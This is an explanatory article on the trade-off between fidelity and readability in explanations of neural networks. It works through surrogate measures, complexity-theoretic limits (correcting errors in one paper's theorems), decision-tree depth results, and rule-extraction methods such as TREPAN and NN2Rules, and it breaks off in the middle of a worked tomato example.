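# Fidelity and readability in explanations of neural networks that add no second black box

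## What fidelity, readability and an added black-box module are

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers that govern those steps. Someone can print out all of these numbers and still have no idea why the network refused a particular loan. Researchers in explainable AI, also known as interpretability, look for explanations a person can understand, such as a list of rules, a small tree of yes-or-no questions, a few weighted inputs, a diagram of the network's internal parts, or a sentence in plain English.

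The target model is the network being explained. The explanation is whatever a method produces about that network, and the reader is the person who has to use it, perhaps a doctor, an auditor or the engineer who built the network. A reader wants an explanation that is true of the target model and that they can follow. These two goals conflict often enough that researchers test for them separately. Researchers often use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for the same property.

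### A model with three inputs

As an example, we use a target model small enough that nothing about it is hidden. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1. It outputs yes when x1 = 1 and x2 differs from x3, and no otherwise. Internally, it first compares x2 with x3, then combines the result with x1.

Suppose someone offers the explanation "yes when x1 = 1". It agrees with the model on six of the eight possible inputs. It disagrees on (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), where x1 is 1 but the other two values are equal.

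### Output fidelity

Output fidelity is how often, or how closely, an explanation predicts the target model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. If the explanation can produce outputs by itself, as a rule or a decision tree can, researchers run it and the model on the same inputs and count the matches. For numerical outputs, they use the average squared difference or R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the explanation reproduces. A text explanation cannot be run, so measuring its fidelity requires people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the usual test, forward simulation, in which participants see an input and the explanation and guess the model's output.

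An explanation's fidelity can depend on the set of inputs used to measure it. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) writes the total disagreement between an explanation and its target as an average over regions of the input space, weighted by how often inputs fall in each region. The three-input model has two such regions. Where x2 and x3 differ, the rule "yes when x1 = 1" is always right. Where they match, the model always outputs no, so the rule is right only if x1 = 0. If x1 is 1 half the time, independently of x2 and x3, agreement is 100% in the first region and 50% in the second, and the overall score depends entirely on how often inputs fall in each.

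| How often x2 and x3 differ | Agreement of "yes when x1 = 1" | Agreement of "always no" | Skill of the first over the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (all eight inputs equally weighted) | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 52.5% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 55% | 95% | −8 |

Every row uses the same rule and the same model. The last column gives a score that Burger defines as one minus the ratio of the explanation's disagreement with the model to a reference predictor's disagreement, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. Here the reference always answers "no". On eight equally weighted inputs, the rule agrees with the model 75% of the time but scores 0, because always answering "no" does just as well.

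The middle row is the more worrying one, because a short explanation can score 97.5% while omitting a whole step of the computation, the comparison of x2 with x3. The score does not reveal the omission, which becomes apparent under a distribution shift, a change between the inputs used to fit or check an explanation and the inputs it is later used on. An explanation's residual is the part of the target model it leaves out.

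Real networks can show the same thing. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate (a simpler model fitted to imitate the network's outputs). The surrogate reproduced the network with an R² of about 0.65 on familiar data and 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth. On the highest-income tenth, which was also absent from training, R² stayed near 0.65. A shift therefore reveals what an explanation is missing only if the new inputs fall where the explanation is wrong. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) reports the percentage drop in fidelity from training data to shifted data as a separate result, which seems sensible.

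An explanation can have high output fidelity and still be inaccurate about the world, because a surrogate is meant to imitate the network, including its mistakes. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. A linear model fitted directly to the data reached 0.78.

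There is also no single agreed measure of fidelity. Many explanations select the words of an input that mattered to the model's answer. A test called sufficiency keeps only those words and checks whether the answer stays the same, while a test called comprehensiveness deletes them and checks whether it changes. Suppose a model rates a review as positive if it contains either "excellent" or "superb", and a review contains both. An explanation that selects only "excellent" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because "superb" still makes the rating positive. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures, and a third based on small changes to the input, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A claim that one explanation is "more faithful" than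 another therefore means little unless its author names the measure.

### Computational fidelity

Computational fidelity is how well an explanation matches the internal steps that produce a network's outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define a strict version, explanatory faithfulness, in which the intermediate values in the explanation should closely match those in the network, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs. They use "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement on outputs alone.

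An explanation can match a network's outputs on every input and still misdescribe how the network computes them. A second network could have one detector for the input (1, 1, 0) and another for (1, 0, 1), and output yes if either is active. It would give the same eight answers as the original three-input model, so the full formula, "x1 = 1 and x2 differs from x3", would have perfect output fidelity to both. As a description of steps, however, the formula is correct only for the original, because the second network has no separate step that compares x2 with x3.

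These two networks give the same output for every input, so researchers tell them apart by changing a value inside the network and observing the effect. On input (1, 1, 0), the original model's comparison comes out as "different" and its output is yes. On (1, 1, 1), the comparison comes out as "same". If researchers repeat the first run but replace its comparison with the "same" from the second, the output changes to no. The full formula predicts this change, but the rule "yes when x1 = 1" still predicts yes because it has no step that corresponds to the comparison.

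*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, to score an explanation by the share of swaps after which it and the network still give the same output. The paper's smallest demonstration is a network that computes AND, which should output true only if both inputs are true. The network is correct on all four possible inputs, but it matches the obvious explanation, in which one internal value stands for the first input and another for the second, on only 81.25% of swaps. This is because each internal value also carries a little information about the other input. One more training step, aimed at the swaps, raised the score to 100% without changing any of the four outputs. Output fidelity is a special case of this score because, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes, swapping in a value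 from the same input changes nothing, which leaves only ordinary agreement on outputs.

Such tests are still rare for explanations that are readable surrogate models. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations. For readable surrogates, they found 34 sources for measures of agreement with the model's outputs and three for measures of agreement with its internals. Some recent work requires both kinds of agreement. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a simple rule as a faithful surrogate only if it passes several output checks, including a correlation of at least 0.85 between its probabilities and the model's, and if the match survives an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

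### Readability and plausibility

Readability is how easily a person can read an explanation and use it correctly. The direct way to measure it is to give people tasks that use the explanation. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check a recommendation against the rules, or decide whether changing one observation would change the result. The researchers recorded how long participants took, how accurate they were and how hard they found each explanation to use.

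Studies like that are slow, and most researchers instead use explanation size, which is any count that stands in for readability. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists the common ones: the number of non-zero weights in a linear formula, the depth of a tree, and the number of conditions in a rule. Lage and colleagues found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, so two explanations of the same size need not be equally easy to understand.

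By any of these measures, "yes when x1 = 1" is very readable, and a reader will apply it without error. But Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, prefer to ask whether a person can predict how a change in an input will change the model's output. A reader of the rule will predict that flipping x3 changes nothing, but whenever x1 = 1, flipping x3 also flips the output. The rule leads to a wrong answer every time in these cases, even though its output fidelity on those inputs is 97.5%. A poor score in forward simulation is also hard to interpret, because the score alone doesn't show whether the explanation is false or the participants misread it.

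Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person expects, whether or not it is true of the target model. Researchers usually measure it by comparing explanations with human judgement. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, measures how far a heatmap, an image that marks the regions a model relied on, overlaps with the known location of a lesion. It also describes a flawed classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the scan. A heatmap that marks this background is faithful to the classifier but implausible, because a person would expect it to mark the tumour.

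The opposite error, a convincing but false explanation, does more harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. They also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps people. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the system and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

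### The added learned module

An added black-box module is a trained component that is attached to the target model to explain it, but that people cannot interpret directly. For example, *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that writes text word by word, to caption a bird classifier's decisions. A large language model used for the same job today is also an added black-box module.

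An added module is a black box only if it is learned and a person cannot follow its working by hand. A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs is learned, but it does not count because a person can start at the top, answer the questions and reach the tree's prediction. A linear formula with a few weights is excluded for the same reason. A fixed template that turns "x1 = 1" into an English sentence is also excluded, because it is not learned. The boundary blurs with size. Lage and colleagues remark that nobody would find a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five, and at some point a tree becomes so large that nobody will read it, even if they could in principle. Learned dictionaries of features, which re-express a network's internal activity as combinations of recurring patterns, are a disputed case. The patterns are combined by simple arithmetic, but they are learned in training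 and people must still work out what they mean.

Leaving out the module does not guarantee fidelity. The rule "yes when x1 = 1" needed no second network but misses half of the computation, while a language model might well produce the full formula. A reader can inspect a rule or a tree in full and test it against the target model, but the content of text from a trained generator may come from the target model or from whatever the generator learned elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg note that training a generator on human-written explanations favours plausibility and does not guarantee fidelity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that generated explanations need a check that could refute them.

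### Views on whether both can be had

Researchers disagree about how much fidelity and readability an explanation can have at once. Weld and Bansal hold that the two almost always conflict, because a complete trace of a large network is too complex to understand and any simplification leaves out some of the truth. People who extract rules, trees or automata (machines with a limited set of states) reply that a compact substitute can track a whole model closely enough to be useful. Advocates of local explanations argue only that a few weighted inputs can account for one prediction at a time. Those who study neurons and circuits think an explanation should come from the network's own parts, since they aim to describe its computation.

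Others would avoid the conflict by building a predictor that people can read directly, which leaves no separate explanation to be unfaithful. Defenders of models trained to write explanations think fluent text justifies adding a second black box if tests can catch its errors. Sceptics hold that no level of agreement on outputs establishes that the computation matches. Some also doubt the usual measure of readability, which is size. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that shorter rules are not necessarily easier to interpret, and calls the evidence on size limited and conflicting.

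## The view that every short explanation must lose something

Weld and Bansal argue that when the full trace of a prediction runs through millions of nodes, "any simplification sacrifices faithfulness". They therefore treat explanation as a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness. They propose interactive explanations, in which the reader starts with a rough version and keeps asking for detail until satisfied.

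The claim is true of the trace almost by definition, because a shorter trace leaves out steps, but it can be false for outputs. For example, an engineer could build a network with a million weights whose output always equals its first input, x1, because everything else cancels out before the last layer. "The output is x1" is much simpler than that network and is right on every input. Anyone who wants to prove that brevity reduces output fidelity therefore has to measure how complicated the network's behaviour is, rather than count its nodes.

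### Counting bits instead of nodes

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard way to do this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as f on every input. The million-weight network above has a tiny K, since a one-line program gives the same outputs. Now suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs and writes down yes or no. Almost certainly no program for that function is much shorter than the list of answers, so its K is about a million bits.

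The choice of programming language matters little. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the function. A more serious problem is that no procedure can compute K in general. A network's weight file and the code that runs it together form one program for the network's function, so their combined length is an upper bound on K. K may be much smaller, but there is no general way to tell.

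### No exact shortcut

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a second function g that approximates the model f, and measures its simplicity by K(g). By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f differ on at least one input.

If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g). But K(g) is smaller than K(f) by assumption, so g and f must differ on at least one input.

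This is correct, even without the constant, and it nearly restates the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f. Because the threshold is K(f) rather than the size of the network, an explanation can be a thousand times shorter than the weight file and still be exact. An explanation shorter than K(f) must be wrong on at least one input, but that might be one in a billion. Rao adds a lower limit on the worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input, but with yes-or-no outputs a single mistake makes that error as large as it can be, so it cannot distinguish a nearly perfect explanation from a worthless one.

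Rao then concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The gap theorem alone cannot support this, because an error on one input in a billion is negligible for most purposes. The conclusion also requires a lower bound on how often short explanations are wrong.

### When the data miss the complicated part

Rao's first attempt at such a limit is a lemma about expected error, the average disagreement over the inputs that occur in practice. The lemma states that every explanation with fewer than K(f) bits has an expected error above zero. This is true when the set of inputs is finite and each input has a positive probability, because every explanation that short differs from f on at least one input.

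The lemma fails when the data never reach the complicated part of the function. In the three-input model, "x1" is a perfect explanation as long as x2 and x3 always differ. That model is too small to be a conclusive counterexample, because the constants in K outweigh its complexity. Suppose instead that a larger model takes a switch bit, a bit x1 and 20 further bits. When the switch is 0, the model outputs x1. When the switch is 1, it looks up the 20 bits in a table of 1,048,576 random bits, so K(f) is about a million bits. If the switch is 0 throughout the data, "output x1" has zero expected error and needs only a very short program.

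Rao does consider data that cover only part of the input space. The proof replaces f outside the data with something simple, which gives a function with a short program. Rao then argues that this leads to a contradiction, because the program plus "the information needed to correct the values" elsewhere would describe f in fewer than K(f) bits. But the corrections add to the length of the description. In the switch example they are the full million-bit table, so there is no contradiction.

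The same gap affects Rao's statement that a perfect explanation needs exactly K(f) bits. An explanation does need that many if it must hold on every possible input, but it may need almost none if it only has to hold on a particular stream of data in which nobody flips the switch.

### Functions with no pattern

Rao's boldest claim about the size of the error concerns random Boolean functions, which assign yes or no by a coin toss to each of the N = 2^n possible n-bit inputs. Rao states that, with probability at least 1 − 2^−n, every explanation of up to about N − n bits disagrees with such a function on at least a quarter of the inputs.

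A crude scheme disproves this. It stores the answers for 60% of the inputs and, for the rest, always gives whichever answer is more common among them. It is wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all inputs, and takes about 0.6N bits plus a small fixed overhead. For large n, that is well under N − n bits.

The slip comes near the end of the proof. Take one explanation, chosen before the coins land. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a run of coin tosses strays from its average, puts the chance that it agrees with the random function on three quarters of the inputs at no more than e^(−N/8). Fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations fit into k bits. So the chance that any of them does this well is at most

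2^(k+1) × e^(−N/8) = 2^(k + 1 − 0.180N),

where 0.180 is log2 e, about 1.443, divided by 8. This is a small number only while k stays below about 0.18N. At k = N − n the exponent is roughly +0.82N, and the calculation limits the probability to something far above 1, which is no limit at all. Rao argues that the shrinking factor wins because log2 e is greater than 1, but the division by 8 brings it down to 0.18.

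Rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of lossy compression, supplies the right threshold. To reconstruct N fair coin tosses with a share D of errors takes about N × (1 − h(D)) bits, where h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D). At D = 1/4,

h(1/4) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811,

which leaves 0.189N bits. The reason is a matter of counting. Out of 2^N possible answer tables, about 2^(0.811N) lie within N/4 errors of any given one. A well-chosen set of about 2^(0.189N) tables therefore has every possible table within reach. A short program can search for such a set, and the explanation then needs only the serial number of the right table. So about 0.19N bits already bring the error down to a quarter, and Rao's theorem is false from there up to N − n.

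The same formula gives the whole curve for a random function. The last column is for n = 20.

| Agreement with the random function | Share of the full answer table needed | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.9% | 30,000 |
| 75% | 18.9% | 198,000 |
| 90% | 53.1% | 557,000 |
| 95% | 71.4% | 748,000 |
| 99% | 91.9% | 964,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 1,049,000 |

Even after the correction, Rao's broader point holds that a function without a pattern has no explanation that is both short and good. Even 60% agreement, ten points better than guessing, takes 30,000 bits, or more than 4,000 characters of plain text. But fidelity falls gradually as the explanation gets shorter, with no sudden drop just below the length of the full table.

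Unlike a random table, a trained network that predicts well on unseen inputs must have learned some regularity, and we can then infer very little from K(f) about the loss at a given size. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* shows that the curve of size against error for an individual object can take a wide range of shapes, whereas Shannon's curve describes an average over many objects. For example, K is about a million bits both for the random table on 20 bits and for a function that takes 27 bits and outputs no unless the first seven are all 1, in which case it looks up the other 20 in the same table. "Always no" agrees with the table on about half of inputs and with the second function on 99.6%.

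### Smooth functions and small neighbourhoods

Rao also treats functions that change gradually. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L times r. To explain such a function when each input lies between 0 and 1, Rao cuts the input space into small cubes and records the output at the centre of each. With d inputs and m cubes along each side, the error is at most L√d/(2m). For L = 1 and an error of 0.1, two inputs need 8 cubes a side, or 64 recorded values. Ten inputs need 16 cubes a side, or about 1.1 trillion values.

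This is the curse of dimensionality, but the calculation shows only that one explanation works, not that shorter ones fail. The function "output x1", for example, is 1-Lipschitz and has a short explanation in any number of dimensions. Rao also states a matching lower limit on the error for every L-Lipschitz function, but this is false for a constant function, which a very short program copies exactly. A limit of this kind does hold for the worst functions in the class. Such a function can have either a small bump or a small dip in each cube, chosen independently, and an accurate explanation has to record which cubes have which.

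Rao is more hopeful about explanations of a single neighbourhood. Any global explanation also applies within a small region, so the best local explanation of the same size is at least as accurate there. If the region has a radius of at most δ/L, a single number matches the model everywhere in it to within δ. Such an explanation is accurate but not very informative, because a reader told that "the score near this applicant is about 0.6" doesn't learn what would change the score.

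Rao claims that larger regions also need only a short program, whose length grows with the logarithm of Lr/δ for a region of radius r. The program in the proof finds which small patch contains the input and returns the value for that patch. Rao counts the bits for the radius, the tolerance and L but not the bits for the values, which can make up nearly all of the program's length.

### A limit for models that generate text

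Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in something missing from Rao's account, the difficulty of the task. They consider a model that assigns probabilities to outputs, as a language model does, and prove that it cannot combine four properties: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. For an input x and an output y their inequality is

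−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −log Q(y\|x) | Log perplexity: how surprising the model finds the output y after the input x. A probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Lower is better. |
| \|e\| | The number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of the model's probabilities for that input |
| L | The most bits any one character takes, 7 for plain English text |
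| 2 log(L\|e\| + 1) | A small charge for marking where the explanation ends |
| C(y\|x) | The length of the shortest program that prints y when given x |
| c | A constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output |

Averaging the inequality over the inputs and outputs that occur in the environment gives a bound that depends on that environment. Apart from the small terms, expected log perplexity plus expected explanation length is at least the expected conditional complexity of the outputs.

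The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. A completely faithful explanation lets a fixed interpreter compute every output probability to any desired precision. With those probabilities, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard method, can encode the output y in about −log Q(y|x) bits, so likelier outputs get shorter codes. The explanation followed by the code for y is therefore a program that produces y from x, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

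Suppose the shortest program that produces a long answer from the prompt takes 10,000 bits, and the model's log perplexity on that answer is 3,000 bits. The explanation then has to supply nearly all of the other 7,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters if the constant is small. A better model requires a longer explanation, with over 1,400 characters needed at a log perplexity of zero.

Complexity that comes from pure chance does not require a longer explanation. If the right output is a thousand fair coin tosses, C(y|x) is about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model also has a log perplexity of 1,000, and "a thousand fair coin tosses" is a short and completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang make the general point that if entropy, the average surprise under the true probabilities, replaces C, the inequality sets no minimum length. The inequality requires a long explanation when outputs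 are intricate but predictable, as in their example of an environment that always produces the same incompressible string. A model that has learned the string predicts it perfectly, and a complete explanation has to contain it. Much of what a language model stores, such as names and dates, is presumably like this.

The inequality is also nearly trivial for a single yes-or-no decision. A program that prints "yes" is a few bits long whatever the loan application contained, so the constant c outweighs C(y|x). The inequality becomes somewhat more informative if the answers to a large batch of applications count as one long output, because one explanation of the whole model then has to account for all of them.

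The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang state this, and they leave limits for partly faithful explanations to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an explanation that gets every probability right to within 0.001. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. That is sensible advice, but the inequality doesn't show how incomplete explanations have to be, and nobody can calculate its right-hand side for a real environment. They call it a "hypothesis" that human language is complex enough for the limit to matter, and they base it on how long good text generation took to arrive.

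### What length has to do with reading

Both proofs use description length in place of readability, a choice Suzuki and Wang defend carefully. A model's published code and weights are already a completely faithful explanation of it. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, that explanation is 56 billion bits long. Someone reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need 14 years to finish. A readable explanation must be shorter than this, whatever else it requires, so proving that no short explanation exists is enough to prove that no readable one does.

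They also answer the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. A short program can print such a text, and the theorem has already ruled out short equivalents.

Rao suggests that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand a function. This goes too far, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and readers have limited time. A very short program can compute the digits of pi, but nobody can tell what the billionth digit is just by reading it. The program that searches for a well-spaced set of answer tables is also short, but it would run for longer than the age of the universe. An explanation that provably must be long will therefore be hard on readers, but proving that a short one exists may not help them.

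### Trees that stop growing

People who extract rules or trees from networks don't write arbitrary programs. They choose a set of simple tests and ask how many a reader must go through. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study decision trees built from a fixed family of tests and use depth, the largest number of tests on any path, as the measure of size. For a given yes-or-no classifier and a given family of tests, they prove that exactly one of these holds:

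- For some distribution of inputs, no finite tree gets the error as low as one might like, so the tests cannot approximate the classifier.
- Trees can reach any accuracy under any distribution, but no general formula limits the depth in terms of the accuracy.
- A constant depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

The result requires the family of tests to have a bounded VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many points the tests can split in every possible way. For richer families, the depth in the last case grows at most with the logarithm of 1/error. It is an open question whether a constant depth is enough for these families too.

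Their running example is the unit ball, which in two dimensions is a disc of radius 1. The classifier outputs yes inside the disc and no outside. Suppose first that every test is a vertical cut, such as "is the horizontal coordinate above 0.3?". The points (0, 0) and (0, 2) have the same horizontal coordinate, so every tree gives them the same answer, although only (0, 0) is in the disc. If the data consist of these two points in equal numbers, every tree is wrong on half of them.

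Trees that can make straight cuts in any direction can approximate the disc as closely as anyone wants by dividing the plane into small cells. But if the data are concentrated in a thin ring around the edge, the cells have to be smaller. A thinner ring requires a deeper tree, so no single depth is enough for all distributions.

The disc becomes easy to classify with straight cuts once a gap separates the classes. Suppose no data fall between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon drawn around the disc fits inside that gap, so eight straight cuts classify every point correctly, however the data are spread. A narrower gap requires more cuts. If the gap is 0.01, a regular polygon needs 23 sides.

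Surprisingly, the theorem rules out anything in between, such as a depth that must grow steadily as the accuracy rises. The proof starts from a weak requirement that, for every distribution, some tree of depth d beats random guessing by a small fixed margin. If this holds, then for any finite set of points, von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory gives a weighted mixture of such trees whose majority vote is right on every point. A bounded number of trees drawn from the mixture votes the same way, and the bound depends on neither the accuracy nor the distribution, so stacking these trees gives one tree of constant depth. If the weak requirement fails, then for every depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth fail, and a blend of those distributions provides a counterexample to any proposed formula for the depth.

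Beyond a certain depth there is nothing more to gain, which seems to clash with the view that shorter always means worse. This finding doesn't contradict the gap theorem, because Bressan and colleagues count tests and Rao counts bits. In one of Bressan and colleagues' examples, a classifier must separate 0 from the positive whole numbers using tests of the form "is the input between 1 and n?". A single test reaches any given accuracy if n is large enough, but no single tree works for every accuracy. Higher accuracy requires a larger n, which takes more bits to write down even though the tree stays one test deep.

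### Parity and the choice of language

A constant depth also need not be small. Any classifier of n-bit inputs, including the random tables, falls into the constant-depth case if the tests can read single bits, because a tree of depth n can test every bit and store the answer for each input.

Parity shows how bad this can be even for a highly regular function. The parity function outputs yes if an odd number of its n input bits are 1. That sentence is a complete explanation, and its length hardly changes with n. But suppose the explanation must be a tree whose tests each read one bit. If the tree's depth is below n, every path leaves at least one bit unread, so the inputs that reach each endpoint can be grouped into pairs that differ only in one unread bit. Exactly one input in each pair has an odd number of 1s, but the tree gives both the same answer. The tree is therefore right on exactly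 half of the inputs at every endpoint, which makes its overall accuracy 50% when all inputs are equally likely.

A decision tree needs depth n to compute the parity of n bits (whether the number of 1s is odd). With 20 bits, a tree of depth 19 can have 524,288 endpoints and still do no better than guessing. A tree of depth 20 can be perfect, but its 1,048,576 endpoints make it unreadable. Even 90% agreement takes about 839,000 endpoints, because only paths that read all 20 bits do better than guessing, and those paths must cover 80% of the inputs.

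Adding the test "is the number of 1s odd?" reduces the tree to depth one. The translation argument that makes programming languages nearly interchangeable doesn't apply to single-bit trees. It requires languages that can express any computation with a fixed amount of extra code, and single-bit trees can't define a pattern once and reuse it. Someone who fits ever deeper trees to a parity network and sees agreement stuck at 50% would be wrong to conclude that the network has no short explanation, because the result only shows a limit of these trees.

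No language can give every function a short, exact explanation. A page of 2,000 plain characters holds 14,000 bits, so any language has at most 2^14,000 different pages, but there are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 bits. Nearly all of those functions therefore have no exact one-page explanation. The proofs show that no general method can make explanations short while keeping them exact. How much fidelity an explanation of a given trained network must lose to be short enough for people to use remains open, because that depends on the shape of the network's function, the inputs it receives and the explanation's vocabulary. Only measured fidelity curves can help settle the question. A short explanation that scores well on the relevant inputs proves that a good one exists, but repeated failures may only mean that the researchers were using the wrong tests.

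## Replacing the whole model with rules, trees or automata

A global surrogate is a set of rules or a tree that imitates an entire network. Its builders don't expect it to match the network every time. They argue that some mismatch is tolerable if a person can read the whole surrogate and someone has measured how often it disagrees with the network on the inputs that matter. An auditor can then search the surrogate for a rule that shouldn't be there, such as one that refuses every applicant from a certain district, and can work out how it would treat a new application, neither of which is possible by reading a million weights. The measured disagreement shows how far to trust the search, and where a mistake would be serious, the auditor can still run the network itself.

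A surrogate can match a network's outputs and still miss its structure, so this argument is only about outputs. Even for outputs, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates surrogates that agree with the model on a finite sample from surrogates that an algorithm forces to agree everywhere, with options in between. The best-known methods date from the mid-1990s to 2022 and were mostly tried on networks that are tiny by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses much the same designs.

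### Growing a tree from queries

Each question in a decision tree splits the data, so a few levels down only a handful of examples may be left for choosing the next question. Craven and Shavlik pointed out in the mid-1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, that this shortage disappears when the tree is meant to imitate a network, because the network can label as many invented inputs as needed.

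Their algorithm, TREPAN, first replaces the true labels in the training data with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree as follows:

1. It picks the unfinished node with the most to gain, which is the one with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. If 40% of inputs arrive at a node and the tree already matches the network on 95% of them, the node scores 0.02. A node with 10% of inputs and 70% agreement scores 0.03 and goes first.
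2. It gathers at least 1,000 inputs for that node. If the training data run out, it invents more by drawing each feature separately, at the frequencies found in the training data, while respecting the answers that lead to the node. The network labels them.
3. It finds the best single yes-or-no test and tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three symptoms are present".
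4. It turns a new node into an endpoint once it is 95% confident that the network gives the same output to at least 95% of the inputs there. Growth also stops when the tree has 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that switch genes on), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and identifying US Congress members' parties from their votes. For comparison, they fitted trees directly to the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

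| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Its internal nodes | Its accuracy | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 81.8% | 84.5% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 87.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 10.0 | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 11.2 | 90.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% |

These are good results for trees of about ten nodes. TREPAN's trees are somewhat more complex than their node counts suggest, because one m-of-n test can contain many conditions. On protein coding, TREPAN's tree had 36 conditions compared with 155 for C4.5's, but on the other three tasks it had more conditions than C4.5's, and about twice as many on promoters.

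The fidelity score doesn't show how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeats. On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Since the network was 3 points more accurate overall, the tree must have been right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of the examples. The network got 9.4% wrong in total, so the tree repeated only about 40% of its mistakes. Avoiding the network's mistakes is good in a predictor, but this tree is supposed to show where the network goes wrong. On the voting data, the tree repeated about 83% of the network's mistakes by the same calculation.

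TREPAN's growth rule favours common inputs. A node that one input in a thousand reaches can score at most 0.001, however poorly the tree matches the network there, so the tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN expands that node. Raising the limit helps only if the network's function suits this kind of tree, and some functions, such as parity, don't. Surrogate trees still trade size against fidelity. *ReasonX* (2026) reports a surrogate tree with 92.1% fidelity to a boosted ensemble of trees, and notes that deeper surrogates would match better but give more complex rules.

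### An exact rule list and what it costs

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) analyzes the network's internal parts instead of querying it. It works on networks of ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Every input feature has to be a category, so numbers such as age must be grouped into bins first.

Their illustration is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). After some simplification, its two hidden neurons are

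n1 = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)

n2 = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

where each word stands for 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if not. The network outputs "ripe" when n1 + n2 is at least 1. For a yellow tomato both neurons are zero, whatever its size. For a red one, both are 1 if it is medium or big and 0 if it is small. The network is therefore exactly the rule "ripe if red and not small".

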